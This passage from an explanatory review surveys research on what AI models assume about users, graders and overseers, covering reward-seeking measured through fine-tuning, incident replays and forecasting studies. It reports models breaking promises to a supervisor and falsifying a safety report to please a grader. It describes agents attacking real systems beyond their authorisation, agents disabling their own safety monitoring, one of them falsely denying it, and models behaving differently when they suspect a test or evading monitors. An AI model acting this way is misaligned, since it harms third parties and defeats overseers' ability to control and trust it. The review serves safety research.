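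After each sentence of reasoning, the researchers cut the text off and asked the model two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it faced and one about its next action. They recorded the probability the model gave each option. This method reads the model's final output rather than its inner layers, so it measures something closer to a stated forecast than to an internal belief. The first question also lists the five kinds of opponent, which the game's instructions never do.

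| Opponent | Identified correctly, before reasoning | Identified correctly, after reasoning | Probability of best action, before | Probability of best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Chooses at random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Cooperates until the model defects, then always defects | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
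| Copies the model's last move | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning usually improved the model's choices, but not always by helping the model identify its opponent. The best action against a random opponent is to defect, and the model tended to defect whenever it was unsure. It therefore played well against the random opponent even though it identified that opponent only about a quarter of the time.

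Reasoning made the model play much worse against the opponent that copies the model's last move. The best strategy is to cooperate, because the opponent will then cooperate too. But after both players have defected for several rounds, this opponent looks exactly like one that always defects, and the model was given only the last ten rounds. It increasingly predicted that the opponent would never cooperate, so it kept defecting. The opponent copied those defections, which seemed to confirm the mistaken prediction, and the model could have gotten evidence against it only by cooperating.

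In 94.6% of the rounds against this opponent that ended with a wrong identification, the model had given the correct one earlier in the round. In later rounds, it expressed less doubt, whether or not its belief was correct. An overseer who relied on the model's confidence would have become more reassured as the games went on.

Within a round, changes in the belief tended to come before changes in the intended action. Against the opponent that always defects, the belief typically settled 29% of the way through the reasoning, compared with 88% against the one that copies. The action typically settled at 98%. For an easily identified opponent, an overseer could see the model's forecast well before its action settled. Tirapongprasert and colleagues haven't yet tested whether correcting a belief at that point would change the outcome. All the opponents also followed fixed rules.

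### Decoding activations into words

The written reasoning may leave things out, so Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used the *Jacobian lens*, which estimates, for any layer and any point in the text, which words the activations make the model more likely to produce later. In one round against the opponent that copies, the lens showed "exploit" about 600 word fragments before the model wrote the word. When words about exploitation appeared among the lens's top 20 candidates during a round, they were missing from the written reasoning 73.9% of the time. For words about punishment, the figure was 70.6%.

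These readings are suggestive but hard to interpret. Twenty candidates at every point in a long text give a word many chances to appear, and the researchers didn't test whether removing a concept from the activations would change the model's choice. It is also unclear from a single word who is doing what. Words about exploitation were more common against the opponent that always cooperates than against the one that always defects. They may reflect the risk of the model being exploited, or its opportunity to exploit a harmless partner.

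A decoder that answers in sentences, like the one in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, could remove that ambiguity. But it may fill gaps with whatever is usually true of people. For example, "The user wants reassurance" could be true of most users without describing anything in the activations. A developer could detect this by testing the decoder on cases where the model is known to assume something unusual about the user.

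## How can one tell which belief about users or overseers a model acts on?

Researchers can train a model to have a known, unusual assumption about people. They can then test both whether a decoder finds the assumption and whether the model's behaviour changes to match it.

One could train two copies of the merging agent that differ only in whether they expect the manager to approve or refuse. If the copy that expects approval merges and the copy that expects refusal asks, the decision depends on the expected response. Steering can test the same thing, but unlike training, it requires finding the right direction in the activations.

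Watching a single agent can't show which belief it acts on, because different beliefs often lead to the same action. For example, an agent may be honest because its developers want honesty or because it expects its grader to reward honesty, and it will behave the same way as long as the developers and the grader agree. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a way to separate these cases. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

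### Why a sentence in the prompt can fail

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new one in the prompt. But the model may not believe the statement, especially if it is odd, such as a claim that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular kind of loop in code. The model may also treat the statement as a test and do what it thinks the tester wants.

Højmark and colleagues tried this method on short programming tasks. Their prompts stated that the grader preferred one of two equally correct code styles, such as single or double quotation marks, while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the other. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured the grader's style by 19 percentage points in one comparison and 40 in the other. After the researchers added a line hinting that the task had a hidden purpose, the model slightly favoured the opposite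 style in both comparisons. One of its responses raised the possibility that the stated preference was a trap.

The researchers also compared an early and a late checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. They expected reinforcement learning to make a model more reward-seeking, but although both checkpoints favoured the grader, the late one did not favour it consistently more than the early one. They think the prompts failed to show the increase because the late checkpoint reasoned more about what the evaluation might be for. That is plausible, but clear cases of an o3 checkpoint recognising a test and then choosing against the grader were rare. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions in general, which would weaken the effect of anything a prompt states.

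### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Contrastive synthetic-document fine-tuning* trains the belief into the model's weights, so the prompt doesn't have to mention it. A language model first writes thousands of documents, such as news articles, company memos and forum threads, set in a world where the belief is true. Researchers then train a copy of the model under study to predict the text of these documents. Højmark and colleagues used about 4,600 documents for each preference they wanted to teach. The documents described what the grader or the users wanted but never showed an AI model acting on that information, because the copy might then have imitated the behaviour without forming the belief.

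Teaching a model one preference at a time gave ambiguous results. A helpful model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may adopt it because it infers that users like it too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read documents about a fictional EU law on coding style. It adopted the style the law required because it concluded that the leadership would support the law.

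Each copy therefore learns two opposing preferences, and a second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses some feature of code, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader wants it, users don't) − *R*(users want it, grader doesn't)

A positive gap means the model favors the grader, and a negative gap means it favors the users. A gap near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may give both equal weight, give weight to neither, or not have learned the beliefs.

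To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gaps correctly showed whom each version was trained to please. For the grader-pleasing version, for example, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader. The researchers suspect they trained this version too weakly, since the original model already favoured the grader.

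### Keeping a promise to a supervisor

The main experiment used o3 checkpoints from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training, not the o3 that OpenAI released. In one task, the model can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use a certain editing tool. But it can't finish the task without that tool, so it must either break the promise or report failure.

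One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
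| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both beliefs change between the columns, but the direction of the effect shows which one influenced the model more. A model that mainly followed its leadership would have broken more promises in the right-hand column. When the grader rewarded completion, the odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high for the late checkpoint and about twice as high for the early one. A second task, which pressured the model to falsify a safety report, produced the same pattern.

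After reading that the grader rewards completion, the late checkpoint had a promise-breaking rate of 87%, close to its rate before it read any documents. But reading that the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the promise-breaking. This suggests that the model already acted as though its grader mostly rewarded finished tasks. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because all of them discussed honesty at length.

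An overseer who read only transcripts would have found it much harder to see that the early and late checkpoints' promises depended on a grader to very different degrees. On separate tests meant to bring out reward-seeking, the two checkpoints behaved at similar rates: they explicitly reasoned about a grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts, and 39 to 42% ended in an action aimed at the grader.

### Other explanations for the gap

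The late checkpoint might have reacted more strongly because it remembered the documents better. Højmark and colleagues examined this in their coding-style experiments, where preference for the grader also grew during training, on average across 14 sets of tasks. Comparisons that didn't involve the grader, such as users against EU law, changed much less. All the checkpoints recalled the preferences accurately when asked directly, but the late one mentioned them more often while working on the tasks. They therefore repeated the analysis using only responses that recalled a preference correctly. The preference for the grader still grew, though on ten of the task sets this left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's responses. The late checkpoint also favoured the grader more than the early one did when they compared responses of similar length.

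Automated graders also scanned about 80,000 responses for signs that the models doubted the documents, and people reviewed those flagged as most suspicious. The reviewers found one response in which a model considered that what it had learned might be a red herring. A model could have doubts without writing them down, and neither this scan nor the memory checks covered the honesty documents, so these checks support the promise result only indirectly.

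Asking a model whether it has learned a belief can give a misleading answer. After training on the EU documents alone, the version of gpt-oss-120b trained to please OpenAI's leadership stated the EU's supposed preference correctly every time. When it had also learned that the leadership had the opposite preference, it was right only 27% of the time. In some of the wrong answers, it recalled both preferences, reasoned about what the leadership would like to hear, and gave the leadership's preference as the EU's.

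The evidence that reward-seeking grows comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. In longer, more complicated tasks, models often failed to use what they had learned. The researchers had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, so if another team finds no gap in a new model, the cause may be a flaw in that team's documents.

The strongest support outside o3 comes from two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on tasks that rewarded cheating on the tests. The gap for one coding style, averaged over the comparisons with the grader, was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned to cheat more readily than Kimi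 K2.5.

### What a model expects of its users

Kumar and colleagues used the same method to change what Qwen3-32B believed about people who use AI assistants. They started from 1,625 realistic scenarios, such as a researcher asking for a literature review, and generated a matching set of documents for each of four motives. In the *prosocial* set, most users want to help others, and in the *antisocial* set, most want to exploit them. In the other two, users pursue their own legitimate goals or just want the task done.

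The copies expressed these views when questioned. A probe was trained on the original model to distinguish true statements about cities and translations from false ones. It also scored each copy's own view of users as truer than the alternatives. The researchers then had the prosocial and antisocial copies play a trust game. The model has $10 and can send any whole-dollar amount to another player. The amount triples, and the other player decides how much to send back. The table shows the average amount the model sent after seeing a record of ten past exchanges in which the other player had been either generous or exploitative.

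| Other player | Record | Prosocial copy sends | Antisocial copy sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Generous | about $8.6 | $7.3 |
| User of AI assistants | Generous | about $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Random device | Generous | $8.9 | $9.0 |
| Person | Exploitative | $4.3 | $0.08 |
| Random device | Exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

When a random device decided the return, the antisocial copy sent at least as much as the prosocial one, so it was not simply reluctant to part with money. The amount it sent to a generous player dropped most when the player belonged to the group its documents had described. This distrust fit the evidence poorly, since a user with a generous record is likely to return money. The prosocial copy made the opposite mistake when it sent $4.3 to a person who had exploited ten others.

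The antisocial copy was also suspicious of ordinary requests. Kumar and colleagues used tasks that each had a benign, a malicious and an ambiguous version. The antisocial copy attributed bad intent to 78% of the benign versions, compared with at most 2% for the original model and the other copies. On the ambiguous versions, it was no less suspicious when past requests had been harmless than when they had been exploitative.

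The model that expected the worst of its users was the most willing to help with malicious requests. On a scale from 0 for refusal to 1 for full help, it averaged 0.27 on these requests, compared with 0.03 for the original model. On benign requests it was slightly less helpful than the original, at 0.79 against 0.87. An overseer who knew only how suspicious the model was would have predicted more refusals.

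### Similar forecasts, different choices

The researchers separately asked each copy how much it expected to get back if it sent the full $10. For an AI user with a generous record, one copy forecast $14.9 and the other $15.2. Yet the prosocial copy sent about $8.6 and the antisocial one $3.7.

If the return is proportional to the amount sent, sending all $10 earns the most under both forecasts and leaves the sender with about $15. The antisocial copy sent $3.7 and could expect to end with less than $12, so its stated forecast can't explain why it didn't send more. It might have seen a greater risk of getting nothing back, which the forecasts wouldn't show because they are averages. Or it might have made the estimate only because it was asked, and not used it in the decision.

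Kumar and colleagues found the same mismatch when they checked their results on Ai2's OLMo-3.1-32B. With a stranger who had no record, the antisocial copy forecast a slightly higher return than the prosocial copy did ($13.2 against $12.6), but it sent only $1.1, while the prosocial copy sent $3.4.

Fine-tuning may also have changed how much the copies cared about other people. In a version of the game where the other player can't return anything, the prosocial copy of Qwen still gave an AI user more on average than the antisocial copy did, a difference that expected repayment can't explain. The antisocial copy's results varied widely between training runs, however. The antisocial copies also scored higher on tests of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

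This change of character was most obvious in a simulated fishery, where five agents share a lake and the fish run out if they catch too many. Groups of five ordinary agents kept the fishery going for all 12 months. When an antisocial copy replaced one of them, none of 15 groups lasted that long, and in every run the copy privately planned to mislead the others in the first month. Documents about exploitative users seem to have made the model more exploitative. The experiment was meant to change only one belief, but here it clearly changed more than that.

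Kumar and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The fishery also collapsed when they rewrote the documents without descriptions of how AI assistants behave. Training on text about misaligned AI produced a different pattern, and training on stories of blameless misfortune did not make the model suspicious of users. These controls suggest that the description of people mattered, but they do not show whether it changed the model's expectations or its character.

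In the partial replication of Cheng and colleagues' work on verbalized assumptions, the score for "the user seeks validation" still predicted validating replies in three copies of the model but no longer did in the antisocial copy. The antisocial copy was more inclined to assume that users wanted validation, yet it was the least sycophantic. Its validating replies correlated instead with the belief that the user was right, at 0.35. Anyone using the validation score to predict sycophancy would therefore have to check that it still worked after each round of training.

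### Replaying real incidents

After an incident, developers can restart the model from a point in the recorded transcript, change one piece of evidence, and see whether the model acts differently. The model may not believe the new evidence, though, because it appears in the prompt.

In four incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

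In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic replayed the run with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the preceding transcript were much more likely to read it as coming from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

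The model's belief about whether the outsiders were real evidently mattered, since it stopped when it was certain they were. But an agent that cares little about harm to outsiders would also continue until it was nearly sure they were real. Similarly, an observer can't tell whether the merging agent is overconfident about the manager or cares too little about a rejected merge.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, assumed it had permission to attack. It recognised that its target was a real company but believed the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company from the exercise network and the company's name matched the fictional target's. In the replay, Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and the model went ahead significantly less often. This result supports the explanation that the model acted on an assumption of permission. It also suggests that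 stating clearly what the model may and may not touch would help.

An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real. In most replays, however, it carried on, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck. Someone who read only the original transcript would have concluded that the model attacked because it mistakenly believed the systems were not real.

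The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar incident in July. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that AISI ran one challenge 122 times, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. A former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told Scientific American that AISI had enabled internet access on purpose. AISI found no resulting harm, and the developer whom Mythos 5 targeted refused its malicious code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

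If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the target was fictional, correcting that belief should have reduced the attacks. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a replay in which the institute told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. It could evidently recognise the harm, which suggests that it failed to act on that judgement. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the model may have taken the statement about a real person for part of the exercise, and its separate answers came from runs in which it had no task to finish.

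The testers also made an assumption when they didn't tell the models to leave real people alone. According to Cyber Daily, AISI said it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. A configuration error also left the challenge with no apparent solution, which AISI thinks pushed the models toward more extreme approaches.

There is less evidence about two cases that OpenAI described in October. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. One of the agents also falsely denied what it had done, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere belief that it had permission, although the denial might have had a separate cause. Here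 too, it could help to replay the cases with the same instructions plus an explicit ban on changing the monitoring. If the agents then left the monitoring alone, assumed permission would be a much more credible explanation.

### The belief that it is only a test

A model that thinks it is in a test is also making an assumption about its users or overseers. It may assume that the users are fictional, which makes harming them seem unimportant, or that an evaluator is watching, which gives it a reason to behave well. Believing it is in a test could therefore make a model look worse in one evaluation and better in another.

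Recent system cards, the reports developers publish about a new model's testing, contain growing evidence that models hold beliefs about their users or overseers. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

Anthropic's cards report beliefs about graders that the models never wrote down. As Højmark and colleagues summarise them, a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic steered against the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently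 and earned less reward. This shows that the model was using the information, which a count of mentions could not show.

These beliefs make improvements hard to interpret. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. They may have become more careful about people, or only when they suspected a test. Anthropic had the opposite problem when it rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The two newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so these runs can't show what they would do to a real target.

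One response is to make the test harder to recognise. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They built simulated tasks that the models could not reliably tell from real use, and found no confirmed sabotage. But a model that can't tell the two apart may suspect a test every time, and behave well in both settings only because of that suspicion.

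Contrastive documents could address that possibility by changing what the model suspects. One copy of a model would learn that tasks of a certain kind are always tests, and another that they are always real work. If only the first copy behaved well, its good behavior would depend on the belief that it was being tested. Højmark and colleagues propose their method for other traits that a model might hide when it suspects a test. They are unsure whether it will work on more capable models, which might notice that the belief was implanted.

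## Does stating a forecast first lead to better decisions?

Before an agent acts, a developer can require it to write down what it expects a counterpart to do. Someone can check that forecast later, but it is less clear whether writing it helps the agent choose better. Requiring forecasts had mixed effects in hide-and-seek, and writing decoded beliefs into the prompt didn't reliably raise payoffs in Sobotka and colleagues' games.

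### Forecasts in a simulated nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers and write a forecast every turn. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. A lead of 5 points on the territory scale won any game immediately.

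Each turn had three phases, and both sides moved at the same time. In the first phase, the model reflected on the situation and on how far it could trust its rival. In the second, it predicted the rival's action, rated its confidence as high, medium or low, and gave its reasons. In the third, it announced an intention, which could be false, and chose its real action in private. The simulation passed the text of each phase to the next, and the model had to explain how its action fitted its forecast.

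The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. They saw only verbal descriptions, but Payne gave each action a number for scoring. Complete surrender is −95, a return to pre-crisis positions is 0 and all-out conventional war is 100. A limited nuclear strike is 450, a threat to destroy cities is 850 and strategic nuclear war is 1000. The steps are very uneven, so an error of about 85 points could mean that a model expected formal protests and met attacks deep inside its territory, but near the top of the ladder it is less than one step.

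| Model | Forecasts | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | 200 or more points too low | Wins against other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 190 | 85 | −6 | 66% | 6% | 8 of 12 |
| GPT-5.2 | about 280 | 97 | +43 | 59% | 11% | 6 of 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | about 180 | 149 | −55 | 51% | 8% | 4 of 12 |

The bias is the rival's actual level minus the forecast, averaged over all turns. GPT-5.2's positive bias means its rivals usually went further than it forecast, while Gemini tended to forecast more aggression than its rivals showed.

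Payne's main text gives these error figures for the games without a deadline, but the appendix gives the same figures for the whole tournament. The whole tournament fits better, because two forecasts per turn over 329 turns make about 650 forecasts. So no separate figures show that forecasts got worse under a deadline, and the evidence for that comes from individual games.

The comparison between models is also rough. About 80 of GPT-5.2's forecasts come from a 40-turn game against itself in which neither side went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration (125). Such a cautious opponent is probably easy to predict. Unforeseeable random accidents in the simulation also raised about 7% of all moves above the level the player had chosen. Payne doesn't compare the forecast errors with those of a simple rule, such as expecting the rival to repeat its last move.

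The models sometimes had the information they needed but didn't use it. Each player saw a list of what its rival had announced and done over the last five turns. Claude matched its announcements in 84% of its low-level moves but went further than announced in 70% of those between 200 and 500. According to Payne, its opponents never adapted to this pattern. When Zhang and colleagues gave a similar list to models predicting students' choices, it corrected much of the excess trust, so such a list evidently doesn't help every forecaster.

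### A warning that didn't change the forecast

In one 12-turn standoff, Claude led GPT-5.2 by 3.98 points at turn 11. GPT-5.2 had made nuclear threats earlier without carrying them out. Claude took this to suggest "internal constraints on nuclear use", but added that "desperation may override those constraints". GPT-5.2 was in a desperate position, far behind with the deadline one turn away. Claude still forecast a nuclear demonstration, such as a test explosion (250 on the scale). GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy Claude's cities (850) and won by knockout.

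Claude's forecast was 600 points too low, even though Claude had named the reason GPT-5.2 might escalate. It seems to have given more weight to GPT-5.2's past restraint than to the deadline.

In two games, Gemini underestimated how far GPT-5.2 would escalate. In one, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might be hiding preparations for a real strike, but forecast only a nuclear threat (350). GPT-5.2 chose a final warning before a strategic strike (950), and an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war. In the other, which Payne (2026) also recounts in *Shall we play a game?*, Gemini predicted that its larger nuclear arsenal would deter GPT-5.2 from using nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 chose a campaign of nuclear strikes (725), and an accident again turned it into all-out nuclear war.

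The moves alone don't show whether Claude failed to expect the escalation or expected it and responded badly. The forecast shows that Claude didn't expect it, and the written reasoning shows that it had at least considered the possibility. More information about GPT-5.2's motives might therefore have helped less than a prompt to consider how a rival behaves when it has nothing left to lose.

The forecasts also help explain why GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models when there was no deadline. It held back, and its bias suggests that it often predicted its rivals would do the same. But on at least one turn it wrote that Claude would probably interpret restraint as weakness, and it held back anyway. In that case GPT-5.2 seems to have prioritized avoiding nuclear war over winning, and a more accurate forecast wouldn't have changed its choice.

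### No games without a forecast

All 21 games required a forecast on every turn, so the study can't show whether forecasting improved play. Payne cites Claude's accurate forecasts and frequent wins as a sign that the models' reasoning informed their decisions. The three models rank in the same order on forecast accuracy and wins, but that would happen by chance one time in six. The ranking by wins also depended on whether games had a deadline. Claude won all six of its games against other models without a deadline but only two of six with one, while GPT-5.2 won six of its eight deadline games.

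The forecast may even have made some decisions worse. A model that acted below the level it had forecast for its rival had to explain why this was the best strategy, which might have discouraged restraint, while a model that matched or exceeded that level had to explain why it accepted the risk, which might have encouraged restraint. Payne could test this by running the same scenarios again without the forecast phase. The test would need many more games than the original study, which had only 21 and produced varied results.

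### Predicting a partner before choosing

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) compared how OpenAI's GPT-4 played with and without a forecast. In one of their games, two players choose between the same two options in each of ten rounds. If they choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. People often settle this conflict by taking turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the options.

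GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it matched the program in half the rounds and earned 50 points. Taking turns throughout would have earned 85. Yet when the researchers asked it to predict the program's next choice, it was right from round 5 onward, so it had noticed the pattern. When it made the predictions as an observer of the game, it was right from round 3.

The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move and reason about that prediction before choosing its own. With this prompt, GPT-4 started taking turns in round 5. It could already predict its partner's moves, but it used the predictions only when it had to write them down first.

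Part of the improvement may come from reasoning in general. In the ordinary condition, GPT-4 had to answer with a single letter, so it couldn't reason first. The new prompt let it reason and also asked for a forecast. A stricter test would let GPT-4 write just as much about the game without predicting its partner's move. Many current models already reason before they answer, so they may gain less from such a prompt.

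The benefit carried over to human partners. Akata and colleagues had 195 people play against GPT-4, with or without the forecasting prompt, and told them their opponent might be a person or a machine. People who faced the forecasting version coordinated with it more often and scored significantly higher. They were also more likely to think they had played against a person. In a prisoner's dilemma, the prompt slightly increased mutual cooperation but made no significant difference to people's scores.

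A better forecast doesn't always benefit the other party. In that prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects against a cooperator gets 10 points instead of 8 and leaves the other with nothing. When the researchers told GPT-4 that its opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which was the best response to an accurate forecast. Similarly, a coding agent that could predict which changes its manager would approve without reading might use that knowledge to get a risky change approved.

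### A diagram of how the opponent decides

GPT-4's forecasts named only the partner's next move. When such a forecast is wrong, it reveals little about what the model misunderstood. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Structured Opponent Modeling, a method in which a language model first sets out how its opponent seems to make decisions. The model uses a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from the facts an opponent might consider to the action it takes.

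In one of the games, five players bid for water each day and lose health if they go without. The graph for one opponent had arrows from its health and money to two unobservable factors, urgency and aggressiveness, and from those to its bid. A coding agent's graph of its manager might have arrows from the size of a change and the date of the next release to the manager's sense of risk, and from that to approval or refusal.

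The graph starts with an arrow from every observable fact straight to the opponent's action. After each move, the language model generates unobserved steps that might have led the opponent to that action. Another call to the model turns these into new points and arrows and merges any duplicates. Only the two steps the model has generated most often stay in the graph. To make a forecast, the model follows the arrows from the known facts to the action, estimating one point at a time. It can use examples of its earlier reasoning about the same opponent that led to correct forecasts.

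The researchers tested this with GPT-4o in a game where five players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 80% of the average wins the round. With the full method, GPT-4o won an average of 53% of rounds across seven kinds of opponent. It won 45% with an existing method that reasons about what the other players think, 35% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 8% when it answered directly. The full method's lead over the existing method was largest against a mixed group of opponents (64% to 42%), but for four of the seven kinds, the difference between the two was smaller than the reported variation in the results. In the water auction, GPT-4o survived 7.8 of a possible 10 rounds with the full method and 7.1 with the existing method.

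Cao and colleagues also added the parts of the method one at a time, against a single kind of opponent.

| Version | Average forecast error | Rounds won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 43.0% | 4% |
| With arrows from facts straight to the action | 30.4% | 19% |
| With unobserved steps in between | 27.1% | 51% |
| With rarely suggested steps removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples of earlier correct reasoning | 25.3% | 61% |

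The simple graph accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. The unobserved steps lowered the forecast error by only 3.3 points, but they raised the share of rounds won from 19% to 51%. Small improvements in accuracy can matter a great deal when only the closest number wins. Describing the opponent's reasoning may also have helped GPT-4o choose its own number in ways that the forecast error doesn't measure. The experiment can't separate these explanations. Every version made forecasts, so the table doesn't compare forecasting with making no forecast.

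The method also uses a lot of computation. Even with a finished graph, GPT-4o processed about 36,000 word fragments per number-guessing game, compared with 4,400 when it answered directly. But the extra text can't explain the whole gain, because a method that explores several lines of reasoning at once used about 24,000 word fragments and won only 22% of rounds.

A model can use a finished graph that another model built. When Meta's small Llama-3-8B used the graph and examples from GPT-4o, it won 31% of rounds against the same opponent, compared with 7% when it reasoned step by step without them. An overseer could also read this written model of the opponent.

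An overseer should still be careful about reading the graph's arrows as causes. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the graph contains dependencies inferred from observation, which they haven't verified as causal. A step such as "urgency" also stays in the graph because the language model keeps suggesting it, whether or not it leads to correct forecasts, so it may be there only because it sounds plausible.

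### Hypotheses that compete

Writing several explanations and seeing which predicts best is one way to avoid keeping one that is merely plausible. In Hypothetical Minds, a 2024 system, a language model wrote hypotheses in ordinary language about another player's strategy and favoured those that correctly predicted what the player did next.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, use short computer programs as the hypotheses. Their system, ROTE, shows a language model a record of someone's behaviour and has it write many Python programs that could have produced that behaviour. It then gives each program a weight:

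weight of program ∝ prior weight × product of P(observed action | program)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Each program predicts one action at a time. ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε among the other possible actions, so one wrong prediction doesn't rule a program out. ROTE runs the programs with the highest weights and combines their predictions. It can also replace unlikely programs with new ones, which helps most when it starts with only a few programs.

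For example, a coding agent might have two programs that predict its manager's decisions. One predicts that the manager will refuse any change to the login system, and the other predicts that the manager will refuse anything that arrives on a Friday. Suppose ε is 0.1 and both programs start with equal weight. If the first correctly predicts nine of the manager's last ten decisions and the second predicts seven, the first ends up with 81 times the weight of the second, or about 99% of the total. The first program could still be a poor model of the manager, because the weights only compare the programs with each other and neither may capture the manager's real reason.

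Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a simple grid world where characters patrol or move coloured blocks. It predicted both scripted characters and human players more accurately than three other methods, including asking a language model directly for the next action. It was about as accurate as people who made the same predictions. But the human players had been asked to act out ten set routines, which suits a method that looks for routines. ROTE did better than people at predicting repetitive behaviour, such as moving up and down between two walls, and worse at predicting players with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

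In a more realistic household simulator, ROTE again predicted the next actions of AI agents doing chores better than the other methods did. Forcing ROTE's programs into a rigid structure made the predictions worse there but did little harm in the grid world with scripted characters. After ROTE had observed a scripted character for 20 steps in one grid, its programs predicted that character's moves in a different grid more accurately than the other methods did, though less accurately than in the original grid.

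These experiments measured only prediction. No agent used ROTE's forecasts to decide what to do, so it is unknown whether the forecasts would improve decisions.

### Why code is easier to check

A program that predicts the manager will refuse changes to the login system gives a definite answer for every request, whereas "the manager is cautious" is compatible with almost any decision. An overseer can run the program on last year's requests, count the errors and see which condition caused them. They can also try it on a hypothetical request and change a single line to see how the prediction changes.

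Code also keeps the explanation consistent with the forecast, because the forecast is whatever the program returns. GPT-4o's explanations didn't always fit its own predictions in Muchovej and colleagues' tests. When a forecast combines several weighted programs, an overseer has to read all of them but can still trace the forecast back to each one.

A program may be easy to read and still be wrong about the manager's reasons. If most changes to the login system happened to arrive on Fridays, both programs above would fit the record, and only a login change on another day, or some other change on a Friday, could show which was right. The agent may also ignore the program when it decides, just as it can ignore a forecast in words. And if the agent has always asked before merging, the record contains no example of how the manager reacts to a change already in place, so the prediction of any program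 fitted to that record would be a guess about the action the agent is considering.

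## What happens when a forecast leaves out how people will react?

A program that predicts a manager's decisions at least makes the manager's response explicit. Forecasts about a population often give only the probability of an outcome, not the assumed reactions it depends on.

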